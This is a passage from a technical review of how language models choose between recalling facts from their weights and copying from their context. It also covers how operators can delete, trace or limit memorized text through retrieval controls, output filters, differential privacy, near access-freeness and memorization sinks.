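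The contributions of attention and feed-forward layers to recall also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than feed-forward layers did. A method for blocking recall in one family may therefore not work in another.

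Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied how the two routes compete. They took 10,000 facts that GPT-2 small completes correctly and put a false version before each, as in the iPhone example, with the word "Redefine:" in front. The false answer scored higher than the true one in 96% of cases. In the early layers, the network represented "Apple" at the position of "iPhone" and "Google" at its own position. Attention then moved both to the last position, and "Google" gained a larger lead after the fifth of the model's twelve layers.

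The most active heads all attended to the position of "Google", including those that favoured "Apple". The heads that favoured "Apple" mostly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". Recall from the weights therefore succeeds in this model largely by suppressing copying from the context, which makes it hard to treat the two as independent.

### Context heads and memory heads

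If some attention heads copied from the context and others recalled from the weights, an operator could choose between the two sources by disabling one set of heads. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported such sets in the later layers of GPT-2 XL in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, and called them context heads and memory heads. They switched off one set or the other in eight models and repeated the false-capital test. With the context heads off, the average share of answers from the weights rose from 49.7% to 93.7%. With the memory heads off, the average share from the context rose from 50.3% to 88.8%.

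Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had earlier achieved a similar effect with a single head in Pythia-1.4b. Multiplying its contribution by −0.7 raised the rate of false capitals from 26% to 86.2%. Adjusting heads in the other direction raised the rate of true capitals by only about six points. The single head specialized in geography. When they applied the same adjustment to facts about companies, products and other subjects, the model gave more invalid answers and used the context less.

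*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test on three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion weights. It found that reading depends little on the attention heads used for recall, but recall depends partly on the heads used for reading. The test scored each head by its contribution to open-book answers, where the prompt includes a document, and to closed-book answers, where it includes only the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the 100 heads most specific to closed-book answers badly damaged those answers but barely affected open-book ones. When the document contradicted the weights, removing these heads slightly raised open-book accuracy.

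Removing the 100 heads most specific to open-book answers damaged those answers, as expected, but it also noticeably lowered closed-book scores. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this drop to the model having to read the question before it can recall anything. A model cannot answer a question it cannot read, so only recall is a plausible target for removal. Similarly, Goodfire's weight edit harmed closed-book trivia answers more than open-book ones.

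Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, provide indirect support from a setting without conflicts. In six models of roughly 1 to 1.5 billion weights, they looked for the heads that matter most for tasks that need stored facts and for tasks that need understanding of a passage. The two sets of heads overlapped little in most of the models.

### Steering a model from one route to the other

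In January 2026, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between the routes without disabling anything. They collected 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact, each with a false answer placed in either a relevant or an irrelevant sentence. For a question about which continent contains Elkhorn Ridge (Antarctica), the relevant sentence put the ridge in the Americas, and the irrelevant one described the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners. They averaged the network's activity over each group and took the difference:

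v = (average activity with irrelevant sentences) − (average activity with relevant sentences)

While the model answered a new question, they added a multiple of this vector to its activity at one layer, h ← h + αv. A positive α makes the network process the context as if it were irrelevant, which favours recall, and a negative α favours copying from the context. They tested Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B, which have about two billion weights each, and an OLMo-2 model with one billion, on two question sets, PopQA and EntityQuestions.

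When the context contained an authoritative false sentence, the unsteered models almost never gave the true answer. Steering at α = 30 restored the true answer in up to 66% of PopQA questions for Gemma2-2B, about 74% for T5Gemma-2B and 25% for OLMo-2. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 74% for T5Gemma-2B and 36% for OLMo-2, and the paper gives both 42% and 53% for Gemma2-2B.

To switch the models from recall to copying, they put vague false sentences that the models normally ignored in the context, then steered at α = −3. One caption gives peak copying rates on PopQA of 34%, 46% and 15% for the three models, but the main text gives nearly the same figures as recall rates before steering, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

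The conclusion that copying is easier to induce than recall therefore rests on how much steering each switch needed and where it worked, not on higher scores. Inducing copying took a tenth of the steering strength that restoring recall did and hardly affected fluency. It worked at the tokens of the false answer, the tokens of the subject or the last position. Restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer, where it shifted attention from that answer to the subject, and it sharply raised perplexity. At α = ±100, the models' fluency collapsed.

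The prompt may have contributed to this asymmetry, as the researchers acknowledge. It told the models to copy an exact answer from the context if one was present and to use their own knowledge otherwise, so a model that recalled the true answer had to go against its instructions. The researchers compared strengths and positions on only 300 questions per benchmark, and none of the models was large.

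### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that whether a head acts as a context head or a memory head can depend on the prompt. Their dataset, ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact and presents each false claim either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage that argues for it. In Gemma-2b, switching off one influential head raised the probability of the capital named in the false claim by 13 percentage points when the claim was a single sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when the claim was a coherent passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

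Few larger parts kept a fixed role either. Li and colleagues switched off each of Gemma's 26 layers in turn, then only its attention part, then only its feed-forward part. They looked for parts whose removal favoured the true answer whether the prompt contained no false claim, a false sentence or a false passage. Six attention parts and one feed-forward part met this condition, but no whole layer did. Combining helpful interventions could also reduce their benefit. Switching off the three best heads raised the probability of the true answer from 3% to 24%, but switching off the ten best raised it only to 14%.

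They explain the reversals with a small mathematical model, a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. It learns both to recall facts and to copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a word. They prove that one head in the second layer can do both jobs, and, in a simplified setting, that ordinary training produces such a head. Given a prompt in which the two jobs conflict, the model recalls the stored fact if

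exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and copies otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes each answer. If C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the left side is about 7.4 and the right side about 5.4, so the model copies. Raising C₂ to 1.5 takes the right side to about 9.0, and the same head recalls. Removing the first-layer head that marks words for copying also turns the second head into a pure recaller, so its role depends on what earlier layers send it.

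Li and colleagues used this analysis to build a more reliable control called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"). They use four example prompts to choose a few heads that push towards the wanted answer in every type of conflict. The software saves the outputs of those heads during a first run of the model, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. Saving the outputs in a separate run keeps them steady, because changing several heads in a single run alters what the later ones receive. The table shows how often Gemma-2b gave the true answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

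| Intervention | No false claim | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Switching off context heads, as Jin and colleagues did | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Running twice (JuICE) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Running the model twice restored nearly all the recall it showed without a false claim. The difficulty that Farahani and colleagues met may therefore come partly from their method, although the two studies used different models and questions. The result also means that a stored fact can remain fully intact while the model gives a different answer taken from its context.

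### What tips the balance

Even without any intervention, small changes to a prompt can switch a model between recalling from its weights and reading from the context. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026) repeated the false-capital experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. Larger models relied on their weights more, as in the 2023 study, but this varied widely between model families. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in the two largest Qwen3 models.

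Wording mattered more than any of these factors. With the original question-and-answer format, Qwen3-32B gave the true capital 2.1% of the time. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead, the rate was 95.2%, even though the same kind of false sentence still came first. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised copying in Pythia-2.8b from 29% to 93% but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points in a Ministral model. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, reduced reliance on the weights by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral's instruction-tuned models.

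Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model's preference for context or memory is not stable. Their tests used bare prompts without the formatting that chat products add, so the percentages do not transfer directly to a chatbot. But even if an operator instructs a model to "answer only from the documents", a user's phrasing could shift the balance between context and memory.

Monitoring whether a model uses its weights or its context may be more practical than controlling which one it uses. *MemoReason* (2026) cites work by Tighidet and colleagues showing that a model's internal activity can predict which source it will use when the two are made to conflict in a controlled test. Only someone with access to the running model could use this signal, and the prediction is easier to check when the sources conflict than in the usual case, when they agree.

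### What deleting from the store achieves

An operator can stop a model from reading the bridge article by keeping it out of the context, without having to control attention heads. No prompt can then make the model copy the article from the context. Retrieval is therefore the most controllable use of a text, provided that the operator removes the file and everything made from it.

Some retrieval systems make this difficult. In graph-based retrieval, a language model extracts people, places and relations from many documents, links them in a graph and often writes summaries of related groups. A summary of roadworks in the region might merge the bridge article with a dozen other reports. If the operator deletes the article but keeps the summary, the closing date can still reach the context. *Lightfoot* (2026) reviews 17 open-source systems of this kind. Five let an operator delete a document,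 but none of these has documentation or tests showing whether the resulting graph matches one that never contained it.

Ordinary vector databases store each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To search quickly, many use an HNSW index, which links similar embeddings so that the search can move from one to the next. Deleting an entry may only hide it and leave its links in place.

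*Ghost Echoes* (2026) compares the search results after a deletion with those from a store that never held the record, and counts the deletion as complete only if the two are statistically indistinguishable. An entry that is hidden but still in the index can fail this test by changing the path of a search and so the other documents it finds, even though the entry's own text does not reach the user. The hidden embedding can also stay in raw storage and backups for months, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) warns that an intruder who obtains those files could reconstruct it. An operator can remove the leftover links by rebuilding the index from the remaining documents, without retraining a model.

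Deletion also covers only the copies the operator identifies. If the store holds nine other newspapers' versions of the bridge story, removing one version changes little. A system that searches the live web may fetch the story again from another site.

### An article in the store and in the training data

Suppose the developer trained the model on the bridge article and the operator also keeps the article in the retrieval store. While the article is in the context, the model might not use its stored version at all. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with a country's true capital and another with a false one, and the model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. They traced the flow of information in those cases and found that the model copied the capital from the true sentence and no longer extracted it from the country's name. The weights may have helped the model choose between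 the sentences, but the answer came from the context.

After the operator deletes the article, the model has to rely on its weights, so its answer depends on how well it learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues asked their models for well-known facts with no false claim in the prompt. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 13% at 160 million weights to 53% at 12 billion, and a Ministral model reached 78%. A large model could probably still recall a closure that national newspapers covered for weeks, but it might not recall one that a single local paper reported once.

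If the newspaper saw the same reply before and after the deletion, it could not tell whether the operator had ignored its request or the model had recalled the fact. The operator can find out by switching retrieval off and asking again. It should remove all documents from the context, since even irrelevant ones can keep the model from giving the answer stored in its weights. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded their trained answer in more than 60% of cases when a passage came first, relevant or not. The operator should also vary the wording, because a model that seems to have forgotten a fact under one phrasing may recall it under another.

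Another possible test is to replace the stored article with a copy altered to read "seven months". If the system then answers "seven", it took the figure from the article. The weights may still contain the true figure, because models routinely follow a false sentence in the context even about facts stored in their weights. In Jeripity Venkata's study, four of the five models did so at least 94% of the time even for the most popular subjects.

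Having the article in both the weights and the retrieval store can also weaken a limit on how much of it the system may show. Suppose the licence lets the operator store only the first paragraph, but the model has memorized the whole article. The retrieved paragraph would then prompt the model as the opening text does in an extraction test, and the model could continue with passages that were never in the store. Deleting the paragraph from the store would remove that prompt, but a user who had the opening could still type it in.

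If the developer left the article out of training, deleting it from the store removes the model's direct access to its text. But the text can remain in conversation logs, and if the operator later trains on those, the article can still enter the weights. The newspaper would need separate tests to detect this from outside. A retrieval-only licence should therefore forbid training on logged conversations that contain retrieved text, and a deletion request should cover the logs as well as the store.

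## Generation: where did a passage come from, and can it be limited?

Suppose a chatbot's reply about the bridge includes the sentence "The harbour bridge will close on Monday for eleven months, the city engineer said", which also opens the newspaper's article. The model may have memorized the sentence, copied it from a retrieved document, or produced it by ordinary prediction, since anyone reporting those facts in newspaper style might write something very close. The newspaper's licence could allow the model to quote a retrieved article but forbid it to recite one from its weights. But it is impossible to tell from the reply alone which of these happened.

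### Running the model with and without the context

The false-capital experiments show which source an answer came from by making the context and the weights disagree. In normal use the two usually agree, so an operator has to compare the probability of the same sentence with and without the article in the context.

Suppose the bridge sentence is 15 tokens long. With the article in the context, the model gives each token a probability of 0.95, which makes the probability of the whole sentence 46%. Without the article, each token has a probability of 0.3 and the whole sentence has about one chance in 70 million, so the model needed the context to write it. If the probability instead stays at 46% without the article, the model could have written the sentence from its weights, but it may still have copied it from the article, as GPT-2 XL did with capitals it already knew.

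*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-run comparison to every token of a long answer. The method collects the most probable candidates at each step, counts those that appear in the context as contextual knowledge, and uses those that are highly probable without the context as a proxy for stored knowledge. The proxy is rough, because "eleven" would count as contextual when it appears in the article, even if the model already knew the figure.

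*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of finding which parts of the context, if any, led a model to make a particular statement. This could help an operator decide which of several retrieved newspapers to credit. If no part of the context was responsible, the operator would still not know whether the model had memorized the statement or predicted it.

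To tell those two apart, an operator can compare the model with one that was not trained on the article. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma, a model of 1.8 billion weights trained only on openly licensed text. Llama continued 180 excerpts from copyrighted novels, 180 biography prompts and 180 story ideas posted online after its training data ended. At each token, the researchers measured how far the two models' predictions diverged. Very large divergences were most common for the novels. TinyComma is much weaker than Llama, so some divergence is expected on any text, but the story ideas control for that. The test can distinguish groups of prompts, but a large divergence on one sentence is only a hint that the model memorized it.

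### Searching the training data

A developer can also look for the sentence in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose public training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a list of every position in the data, sorted in advance by the text that follows it. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a search can find them by repeatedly halving it. For each position in a reply, the tool finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the matches that are long and made of rarer words, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an average reply of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

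A match proves that the training data contains the words, but not that the model took them from there, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the output. The absence of a match is more informative, because a model cannot have memorized a sentence word for word from data that lacks it. But small changes can hide a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace trailed another method by about 30 to 45 points on a 100-point measure of how high each method ranked the true source. The new names broke matches into short pieces that many documents share.

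Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, use counts from the training data instead of matches. For each token in a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, they take the model's 20 most probable candidates. They calculate the rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and how often each follows the same preceding words in the training data. Two further scores use words from the question and from earlier in the answer.

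In one example, a model counting fruit in a list wrongly wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The score for the immediately preceding words was 0.81, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase, while the score for the question was 0.03. Across the tests, the immediately preceding words had the highest score for up to 67% of wrong tokens. This does not mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors, because the scores are correlations and one of the three scores will be highest even when all are low. The scores also detect common wording, so they would be little help in determining whether a model had stored one newspaper's sentence.

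Even an operator with the weights, the training data and the logs may find no single origin for a passage. If the model would write the bridge sentence with or without the article in its context, training and the article are each enough to produce it, and there is no firm way to test compliance with a contract that allows one source and forbids the other.

### Filters on the output

A filter avoids this problem because it blocks matching text whatever its origin. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) examined the filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. At the time, it could withhold suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters. They also built a stricter filter, MemFree. During generation, whenever the next token would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens from the training data,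 MemFree removes that token from the candidates and the model picks another. A Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one, makes the lookup fast. The table took up 1.6 gigabytes for ten-token sequences that occurred more than once in an 800-gigabyte collection.

MemFree guarantees that none of the stored sequences appears in the output. But a model can satisfy this guarantee by changing only one token in every ten and copying the other nine from the newspaper. Ippolito and colleagues found that models made such changes without being instructed to, by misspelling a word, altering punctuation or writing "&" for "and". Copilot's filter also let memorized code through when a prompt led the model to make superficial style changes. When the researchers counted such near-copies, they found up to twice as much memorization as exact matching had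 shown. They set the threshold for a near-copy by inspecting examples and caution that it may count too many or too few.

Filters in current products may be better than Copilot's was in 2022, but the simpler safeguards did badly when He and colleagues tested them in 2026 on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured how much each safeguard narrowed the gap in copying between a large model and one trained on openly licensed text. An instruction not to reproduce copyrighted material never closed three-quarters of the gap, and one model copied slightly more when given the instruction. MemFree, a blocklist filter, closed that much of the gap for one of six pairs of models. Its blocklist held only one retrieved passage per prompt, so a filter covering a developer's whole collection might do better.

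A paraphrase passes any filter that looks for matching words. Looser matching would catch more near-copies, but it would also block other people's ordinary sentences about the bridge. The filter would block licensed quotations too, unless the operator exempted text from the retrieved article. Filtering also leaves the memorized text in the weights.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one example, so the protection stays with the weights. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

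Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference one example can make. Suppose ε = 2, δ is about 10⁻¹⁰, and a model trained without the bridge article has a one-in-a-billion chance of reciting it in response to a given prompt. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the article can raise that chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion. The limit holds for any way of using the finished model, including downloading and fine-tuning it. To achieve this limit, the developer calculates each example's gradient separately, scales down any that is too large, and adds random noise to the batch's combined gradient.

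*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights, trained entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). Its developers prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training passages, and it never produced the next 50 tokens of any passage, even allowing for 10% of edits. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had been trained without differential privacy and showed some memorization. The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two models trained in the ordinary way.

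| Benchmark | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It trailed Gemma 3 most on trivia, as one would expect if rare facts depend on few documents. Gemma 3 also used a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

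The guarantee depends on what counts as one example. For VaultGemma it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each repetition counts separately. The guarantee therefore protects a widely copied story much less than one that appears once. If ten newspapers print the bridge story, the inequality has to be applied ten times, and the factor of 7.4 becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million. The limit on the chance that the model recites the story then rises from 7.5 in a billion to about 49%. That is the worst case the mathematics allows, and VaultGemma's test found no recitation.

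Differential privacy also treats a fact and its wording alike. If a model trained without the article would answer "eleven months" 2% of the time, then with ε = 2, adding the article can raise that to at most about 15%, even though the newspaper might have been happy for the model to learn that fact.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a condition on a model's output instead of its weights. For each copyrighted work C, they assume a "safe" model that had no access to C in training. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

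log₂ [p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)] ≤ k

So p is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce anything resembling C. With k = 10, the factor is 1,024. If the safe model has a 10⁻³⁰ probability of writing the article's opening paragraph, p has a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁷.

Training a safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the data into two halves and train a model on each. If no work appears in both halves, at least one model is safe for any work. Suppose the first model recites the bridge article half the time, the second recites a chapter of a novel half the time, and otherwise they write the same ordinary text. For each possible output, the method takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Neither model recites the other's text, so both recitations get a probability of zero. Each piece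 of ordinary text becomes twice as likely as in either model, so k is 1.

A near access-free model can learn a fact from an article without being able to reproduce the article. Raising the probability of "eleven" from 2% to 95% takes about 5.6 bits, well within a limit of k = 10, while reproducing a whole paragraph would take far more. But the condition covers only the model's output, so a network whose weights encoded its entire training set could satisfy it, as Vyas and colleagues note.

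Near access-freeness also does not restrict copying from the context, and neither does differential privacy. If a prompt contains a work and asks for a copy, the safe model will copy it, so p may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. For a chatbot that retrieves the bridge article, near access-freeness limits recitation from the weights but not quotation from the retrieved article, which would need other controls.

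He and colleagues built a version that works with existing models. At each token, their method blends the predictions of a large model with those of a small one trained on openly licensed text, giving the large model as much weight as a budget for divergence from the small model allows. Unused budget from harmless tokens carries forward. Copying tends to start early in a reply, so the method starts with a smaller budget when the large model seems to have memorized the prompt. With Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, the method closed at least three-quarters of the copying gap and slowed generation by a factor of only about 1.1. In the biographies it wrote, 53% of the claims checked out, compared with 37% under MemFree and 9% for TinyComma alone.

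The measured drop in copying is better evidence than the guarantee. He et al. tested budgets of 0.1 to 20 units per token over 200 tokens. If the small model gave each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 10%, always reciting that passage would use about 460 units. A budget of 1 unit per token allows 200 units in total, which by itself would permit a recitation in more than 40% of attempts.

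### Does near access-freeness prevent copying?

Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses a deliberately bad training method that stores each work with a description of its ideas and returns the work whenever a prompt matches the description. Suppose the data is split in two as before, and a user types "harbour bridge closure, eleven months". The model trained on the bridge article returns it with certainty. The other model writes ordinary text and gives the article a probability of, say, 10⁻⁴⁰. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each text gives 10⁻⁴⁰ for the article and zero for everything else, so the article becomes certain when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their method lets k vary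 with the prompt, and here k is about 133 bits.

A small, fixed k does not solve the problem either, because it limits each answer separately. Suppose a safe model answers 0 or 1 at random. With k = 0.1, another model may output the correct value of one bit of its training data 53.6% of the time. A user who asks often enough can work out the bit from the majority answer, then repeat this for every other bit to recover the whole dataset.

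Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice. But Cohen also describes some experimental evidence of failure, from a 2024 attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator. When prompted with the original image's caption, the generator copied the image in 0.40% of single attempts, and in 13.64% of cases when the attacker kept the closest of many attempts. Cohen adds that the generator used a modified version of the method Vyas and colleagues proposed.

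*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both guarantees are too strict for copyright, which lets people use facts, ideas and works whose protection has expired, and permits some parodies and quotations. A limit of a few bits leaves room for a fact but not for a long parody. Defining the safe model so that it sees the work and uses it only in lawful ways doesn't solve this, because the output must also stay close to the safe models for all the other works. If those models never saw the parodied work, they would give the parody almost no probability.

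The guarantees are also too lenient, because protected material can reach a model through other documents. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph might still reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's picture. Similarly, a "safe" model trained without the newspaper's article but with nine reprints of it could reproduce the article. A famous line that many websites quote would probably appear in both halves of a split dataset, so taking the smaller probability would not suppress it. Vyas and colleagues recommend removing duplicates or grouping related works so that a developer leaves them out together, but they expect this to be approximate.

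Cohen agrees that neither guarantee could replace copyright law and looks instead for conditions that are enough to prevent copying. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers recreate a product from a description without seeing the original. Let β be the highest probability that a user would copy a work with the help of a model trained without it. A "blameless" user is one whose β is very small. Cohen proves that if the training is differentially private and at most one item in the dataset derives from any copyrighted work, the user's overall risk of copying is at most

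(e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ

where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the dataset. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen's paper gives one in a million for this case, which does not satisfy the formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so even this lax target may be out of reach.

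Cohen concedes that nobody can check whether a user is blameless. Removing every derivative of every work from a pre-training collection is hopeless, though it might be feasible for a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of items. Cohen therefore also proposes a simpler rule, under which the model provider pays for an infringing output if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could apply that rule to the bridge story by counting its copies in the dataset, without establishing how the model came to write the sentence.

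## Models built to store memorized text and facts separately

Some researchers change the training so that material a developer may want to remove collects in a known part of the network, which the developer can then delete. Removing the same material from an ordinary model is harder, as the side effects of Goodfire's edit showed, because training spreads it across weights the model also uses for other things.

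### Repeated stories and random strings

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first measured how hard it is to remove memorized text after ordinary training. They trained a model of about 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories that each appeared once and 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. In a second version of the data, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text, and switched those neurons off.

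Both methods worked only partly. Removing the natural stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random strings did. One method, integrated gradients, was highly effective on the random strings but worked poorly on the stories. During training, the loss on the repeated stories had fallen together with the loss on new ones.

Memorizing natural text relies on general language skills, as the Pythia experiments suggested, and Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple network with two linear layers, whose combined effect is a single matrix W. Let W* be the smallest matrix that fits every example except the repeated one, and let Δ be the size of the change in output needed to memorize that example. The network could keep the memorized example separate by adding one component to W* that responds only to features unique to that example. Deleting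 this component later would affect nothing else. The squared size of the resulting matrix would be

‖W_separate‖² = ‖W*‖² + Δ²

Alternatively, the network could spread the change over the k components that W* already has, plus one new one. If the existing components have strengths σ₁ to σₖ, the squared size is at most

‖W_entangled‖² ≤ ‖W*‖² + 2 · Σᵢ σᵢ · Δ/(k+1) + Δ²/(k+1)

If Δ = 2 and W* has three components of strength 0.1, the separate solution adds 4 to the squared size, while the spread-out solution adds at most 1.3. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such a network, from a suitable starting point, ends at the smallest matrix that fits the data, so it will not end at the separate solution. The proof assumes that a spread-out solution fitting the data exists, and a language model is far more complicated than two linear layers. But the theorem gives a plausible reason why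 ordinary training would mix memorized text with general skills even when the model has a separate place for memorized text.

### Why separate updates were not enough

An obvious remedy is to let repeated texts update only one set of neurons and all other texts update the rest. This is a form of gradient routing, a technique Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses the label on each training example to determine which weights the example may change.

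When Ghosal and colleagues tried this on the stories, the model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and ended up worse at predicting new stories, even with all its neurons switched on. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, which were good examples of English. Switching off the memorization neurons made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training continued.

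The two sets of neurons received separate updates, but both contributed to every prediction. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary sentence is 10 and the memorization neurons happen to contribute 3. The general neurons then learn to contribute 7, so the output falls to 7 when the developer deletes the memorization neurons. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. They prove, again for a simple linear network, that deleting the memorization neurons does not produce the same model as training without the repeated text.

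### A pattern of neurons for each sequence

Their own design, Memorization Sinks, lets every text update the general neurons. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are always on, and the remaining 30% form a pool of "sinks". The software uses each training sequence's identification number to choose which sinks to switch on, so a repeated story activates the same sinks every time. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

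Different sequences share sinks. In the 344-million-weight model, each layer has about 1,230 sinks, and each sequence activates about 370 of them. If the patterns are random, any two sequences share about 110.

Almost every text strengthens general patterns such as grammar, but a story's exact wording fades between its repeats as the model trains on other texts. The design makes use of this difference. A sink is off for most other texts, so it keeps more of the wording. When the story returns, the model already predicts it well, so the general neurons have little left to learn from it. They also cannot come to depend on any given sink, because it is usually off.

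With the sinks switched off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Switching them off also raised the model's loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, mostly on web text, with a small share of repeated stories. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap without making the models worse at predicting new stories.

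Closing half of the gap in loss between memorized and unseen stories may be enough to prevent most recitation. Suppose the average loss per token is 2.0 on unseen stories and 0.01 on memorized ones. Raising the loss on memorized stories to about 1.0 lowers the chance of completing a 50-token passage exactly from about 61% to about 2 in 10²². But the general neurons could still hold some passages in full even when the average loss is higher, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested the design against deliberate extraction.

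The design also depends on recognizing repeats. The sinks still worked when the researchers gave 10% of repeats a wrong number, but at 50% the sinks isolated much less of the memorized text. Software that detects near-duplicates could give the ten newspapers' versions of the bridge story the same number. It would probably miss a blog post that quotes three paragraphs of the story, so those paragraphs would activate a different pattern of sinks.

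### Reserving part of the network for one subject

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses a related approach to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, however that knowledge is worded. Its method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the subject. In the main experiment, on biology, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. A classifier sorts the text into three groups, and each group is treated differently during training.

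| Training text | While the model predicts the text | When the software updates the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network is on | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights change |
| Unlabelled or doubtful | Whole network is on | All weights change |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. During training on text with other labels, the rest of the network runs without the reserved part, which reduces co-adaptation.

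Gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues first implemented it, blocks the error signal at chosen points inside the network. This also changes the signal that reaches earlier layers, which disrupts their training. The method covers only some layers, and biology text can still change some of the weights that carry each layer's results back to the rest of the network. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for the protected weights in all layers just before the update. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia, the original gradient routing reached about the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached after a fifth of its training. A variant that closely resembles Memorization Sinks also did worse than selective gradient masking, although it was used there to remove biology, not repeated text.

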